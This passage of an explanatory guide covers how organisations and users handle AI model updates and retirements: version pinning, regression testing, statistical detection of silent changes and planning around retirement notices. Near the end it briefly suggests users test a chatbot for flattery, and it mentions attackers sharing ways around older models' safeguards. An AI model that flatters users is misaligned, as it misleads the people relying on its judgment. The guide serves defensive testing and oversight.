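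Bradley recommends contract terms that require the supplier to announce each model update in advance, document what changed and why, and wait an agreed period before applying the update to the customer's live system. The customer should then check from time to time that the notices arrive. A small customer may not be able to negotiate these terms, and would then have to rely on the supplier's standard policy and its own tests.

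### Fixed names and moving names

A customer's software names a model in every request. The customer can pin a version by using a name that always refers to it. Other names move to a newer version when the supplier releases one. The examples below draw on OpenAI's list of retirements, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and an essay called *Version Drift*.

| Supplier | Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
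| OpenAI | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | One dated version |
| OpenAI | gpt-4o | Whichever GPT-4o version OpenAI chooses |
| Anthropic | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | One dated version |
| Anthropic | claude-opus-4-5 | The same model, without the date |
| Anthropic | claude-opus-5-5 | A newer model whose name has no date |
| Google | Gemini names with "latest" | The newest release, changing with each one |

A model name without a date can still refer to one fixed version, since Anthropic has stopped putting dates in its model names. The customer has to check the supplier's documentation to find out whether each name is fixed.

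Pinning a model version doesn't fix the servers and software that run it. OpenAI has attached a code to some answers that identifies this set-up. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six OpenAI model names for two months. The four dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. This doesn't show that the answers changed, and most of the differences may have been harmless. But a fault in the servers or software can still affect customers who pin a version, as Anthropic's misrouted requests did in 2025.

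### Testing a new version before switching

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that customers treat each new version as a candidate that has to earn its place. Combined with pinning, their procedure has five steps:

1. Pin the version now in use.
2. Build a regression test set from the organisation's own work, grouped by what could go wrong.
3. Set a pass mark for each group before seeing any results.
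4. Run the old and new versions several times on the same cases.
5. Switch only if every group passes, and keep a fallback.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters. It takes 500 past cases, removes the patients' identifying details, and makes sure that 100 of them involve a drug allergy. (The number of cases it needs depends on how rare a fault it must rule out.)

| Check | Pass mark | Old version | New version |
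|---|---|---|---|
| Letter names the allergy | All 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Records system accepts the letter | All 500 | 500 | 488 |
| Doctor approves the draft unchanged | At least 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Typical waiting time | Under 10 seconds | 6 seconds | 4 seconds |

The doctors prefer the new version, and it might also score better on an average of the four checks. But the records system rejects 12 letters because the new version renamed a heading, so the hospital doesn't switch yet. It adds an instruction about headings and runs all the tests again.

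The hospital was right to try the new model with the old prompt first. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, rates changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of change and advises testing each separately before testing the combination. If the hospital had changed both at once, it couldn't have told whether the model or the prompt had caused a fault.

Chishti and colleagues tried their procedure by hand, with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed reliable from model to model, while tasks that required a strict data format often failed. The trial was small, with three to five runs of each prompt, and some prompts passed in one run and failed in the next. The researchers chose their pass marks by intuition and don't yet know how to set marks that catch real faults without constant false alarms.

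Past cases can be out of date, so the hospital should also try the new version on current work. For a week or two, it can send a copy of each real request to the new version while doctors see only the old version's drafts. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare answers, speed and cost before switching. If the model can take actions such as booking appointments, the hospital must disconnect the new version from the booking system during the trial, or patients will be booked twice.

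The old version is the easiest fallback until the supplier retires it and requests to it fail. The hospital then needs a different fallback, such as another supplier's model that has passed the same tests, or staff who can write the letters themselves.

A customer should also keep its tests and prompts on its own systems. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its Evals service, which customers used for such tests, and for a feature that stored their prompts. Customers who relied on either had about six months to move their material elsewhere.

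### Detecting an unannounced change

The best-known early evidence that a familiar model could change came from a 2023 comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that this partly measured formatting. The June version put marks around its code to display it neatly, and the test tried to run the answers with the marks included, so even correct code could fail. The marks would still have been a real fault for a company whose software ran the answers directly.

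The study compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, although Chishti and colleagues cite its result as a change without a new version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and offer better evidence on unannounced changes. They monitored 189 endpoints, each one model sold by one company, for up to several months in 2025. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible start to its answer.

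They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three involved models with public weights, which many hosting companies run on their own servers. The companies confirmed none of the changes, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Customers of hosting companies therefore seem to have more reason to watch for silent changes than customers who buy a pinned version from OpenAI.

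#### Comparing the distribution of answers

Most customers can't see those probabilities, but they can ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five short prompts that require a model to choose from a fixed list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Even when a model chooses "at random", it picks some options more often than others, and this pattern differs from one model to another.

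The tester first collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted source. A later check collects 50 answers to each, or 250 in all, and compares the two sets with Pearson's chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected counts are those that would occur if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. Suppose a model chose red 600 times, blue 300 times and green 100 times in the first 1,000 answers, then red 15 times, blue 25 times and green 10 times in the later 50. If nothing had changed, about 29 of the later 50 answers would be expected to be red. The statistic is 18.0, and chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 8,000 checks (p = 0.00012).

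The tester then combines the p-values from the J prompts with the Cauchy combination test:

T = (1/J) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A very small p-value becomes a very large number in this formula, so one revealing prompt can outweigh several uninformative ones. If the other four prompts each give a p-value of 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0006, well below the usual limit of 0.05. A simple average of the five p-values would be 0.4, so a tester who relied on it would miss the change.

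Miao and colleagues tried the method on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by secretly replacing each model with every other one. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Checking one of these four models once cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

That success rate is an average over 15 replacements and only one case in which nothing had changed, so it is weak evidence of how often the test raises false alarms. A customer who tests every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and should repeat the test before acting on any alarm.

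Miao and colleagues designed the test to catch resellers who deliver a cheaper model than they advertise. To detect changes over time, a customer can save answers from the version it validated and compare later answers with them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin describe this approach for their own, earlier test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The customer has to keep its settings the same, because a new system prompt or a different level of randomness can trigger the test even if the model hasn't changed. If the supplier made such a change, the customer would still want to know.

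#### Smaller changes

Replacing a whole model is easy to detect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for much smaller changes by finding prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. With randomness set to zero, a slight change in the weights can make the model start with the same word every time. Using five such prompts and three answers to each, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. This score is not a detection rate, because the number of changes a tester catches depends on how many false alarms the tester accepts.

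They also watched 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of these changes in its change log. It had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method needs a setting called temperature to be at or near zero, but Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change this setting.

None of these tests can show an organisation whether a change matters. An alarm is a reason to run the organisation's own regression tests, which some organisations also run on a schedule. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for customer-service chatbots that repeats its full test set every day, so staff learn within 24 hours if a test that used to pass now fails. Daily testing costs more than requesting 250 one-word answers, but it directly checks the work the organisation cares about.

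### GitLab's turnaround time

A customer can plan around a supplier's dates only if it knows how long its own validation takes. GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, uses this time as the main measure of its model validation. It measures from when someone submits a model for evaluation to when the validation team delivers its report. The target is five business days for a model from an existing vendor and 15 for one from a new vendor.

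GitLab's measure counts only open-source models because GitLab can't control how quickly other model providers respond. It therefore leaves out the proprietary models GitLab evaluates, where delays depend most on the supplier. It also leaves out the time before anyone submits the model and the time between the report and the model's release to users. GitLab must give 30 days' notice before it uses a new hosting company for customer-facing features, which is longer than the 15-business-day target.

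The teams that build GitLab's features create their own test data and are responsible for quality. If a team spends three weeks assembling good test cases before it submits a model, the turnaround time doesn't include those weeks. It also doesn't reflect how thorough the tests were, although GitLab's reports do cover quality, speed, cost and legal approval.

An organisation planning a switch would find it more useful to measure the time from when the new version becomes available to when the last user has moved to it. It could still record GitLab's interval as one stage of that period.

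### Working back from a retirement date

Suppose a supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire a version, and the customer needs 35 days to validate the replacement. If testing starts on day 25, the latest possible date, it ends on the day the old version stops working, and a single failed test leaves the customer with no validated model.

A safer plan includes time to fix a fault. If repairing and retesting one fault takes ten days and moving users to the new model takes five, the customer needs 50 days and must start by day 10. The table applies both plans to the notice periods that suppliers now publish, including that of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other companies' models.

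| Supplier and type of model | Notice | Latest start, 35-day plan | Latest start, 50-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | At least 6 months | About day 145 | About day 130 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | At least 3 months | About day 55 | About day 40 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | At least 60 days | Day 25 | Day 10 |
| OpenAI, preview models | Sometimes 2 weeks | 21 days before the notice | 36 days before the notice |
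| DigitalOcean | 14 days | 21 days before the notice | 36 days before the notice |

Some customers get only Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days. On 23 November 2026, the company announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. A customer that needs 35 days has to begin by 18 December and test through Christmas and New Year. A customer on the 50-day plan had to begin by 3 December.

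OpenAI can shorten its notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, three months later. A user on OpenAI's developer forum objected that this was "without required notice". OpenAI also retires model names containing "latest". According to its *Deprecations*, customers had 60 days to stop using codex-mini-latest.

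The retirement date can also depend on where the customer buys the model. Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's cloud service set their own dates for Claude models. Anthropic emails customers who use its API directly, but warns those on cloud platforms not to rely on getting an email.

Customers can start testing a replacement before they receive a retirement notice. Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model. That date is 22 September 2027 for Opus 5.5 and has already passed for Haiku 4.5, so a customer still using Haiku 4.5 could receive 60 days' notice at any time. Opus 5.5, the recommended replacement for Opus 4.5, had been on sale for two months when Anthropic gave notice of Opus 4.5's retirement. A customer that had tested Opus 5.5 in October would now only need to confirm its results and move its users.

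Suppliers retire old models largely because of cost. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a model running past its shutdown date. A hospital that can't finish validation by then could ask about this, preferably before signing the contract.

### When pinning delays a safety fix

A customer that pins a version avoids faults introduced by later updates but keeps the faults already in that version. If the supplier finds that a version gives dangerous advice and fixes this in the next one, customers on a moving name get the fix at once, while a pinned customer's users remain exposed until the customer switches. Attackers also have longer to find and share ways around an old version's safeguards. Anthropic labels some older models "legacy", meaning that they no longer receive updates.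 In May 2026 it warned that models awaiting retirement were likely to be less reliable, though the warning is no longer on its current page.

Waiting also makes the eventual change larger. A customer that moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 skips 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. It avoids four validations, but if something goes wrong, it has to search a year's worth of changes for the cause.

For most organisations whose mistakes could hurt people, pinning is still the better choice, because a moving name can give users an unchecked version overnight. The customer should limit how long it stays on one version and prepare a faster process for adopting safety fixes. When a supplier announces one, the customer can run its most important automated tests the same day, give the new version to a small share of users, and finish the slower checks afterwards. If the new version fails the quick tests, the customer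 can block the dangerous type of request with its own filter while it works on the problem.

If users of a brainstorming tool read every answer and no automated process depends on the answers' format, the customer may reasonably save itself work by using a model name that the provider redirects to new versions.

### What individual users can do

Someone who uses a chatbot through its website or app usually can't pin a version or postpone an update. The app may show a model's name, but usually not its exact version. The supplier also decides how long older models stay available. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed a group of models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and three GPT-5.1 models on 11 March. Business customers kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, until 3 April. Anthropic's *Adapt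 to new model personas after deprecations* tells users to expect most models to last about a year.

A user can still make a simple check by saving five or ten questions from their own work for which they know the right answers, and asking them again after an update. It's best to ask each question several times, each time in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, because answers vary by chance and earlier conversations can influence them. To check for flattery, a user can present the same plan once as their own and once as a rival's, and compare the responses. These checks can reveal a large change in the kind of answer the user depends on, but not a rare fault. Passing them is no reason to trust the chatbot about a medicine dose without asking a pharmacist.

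Users can also read the release notes, report bad answers, and save copies of any conversations or instructions they would miss. A user with some technical skill can pay for a model through the API, where old versions often stay available longer. GPT-4o remained there after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, but on 14 January 2027 OpenAI will shut down the remaining dated versions on its retirement list.
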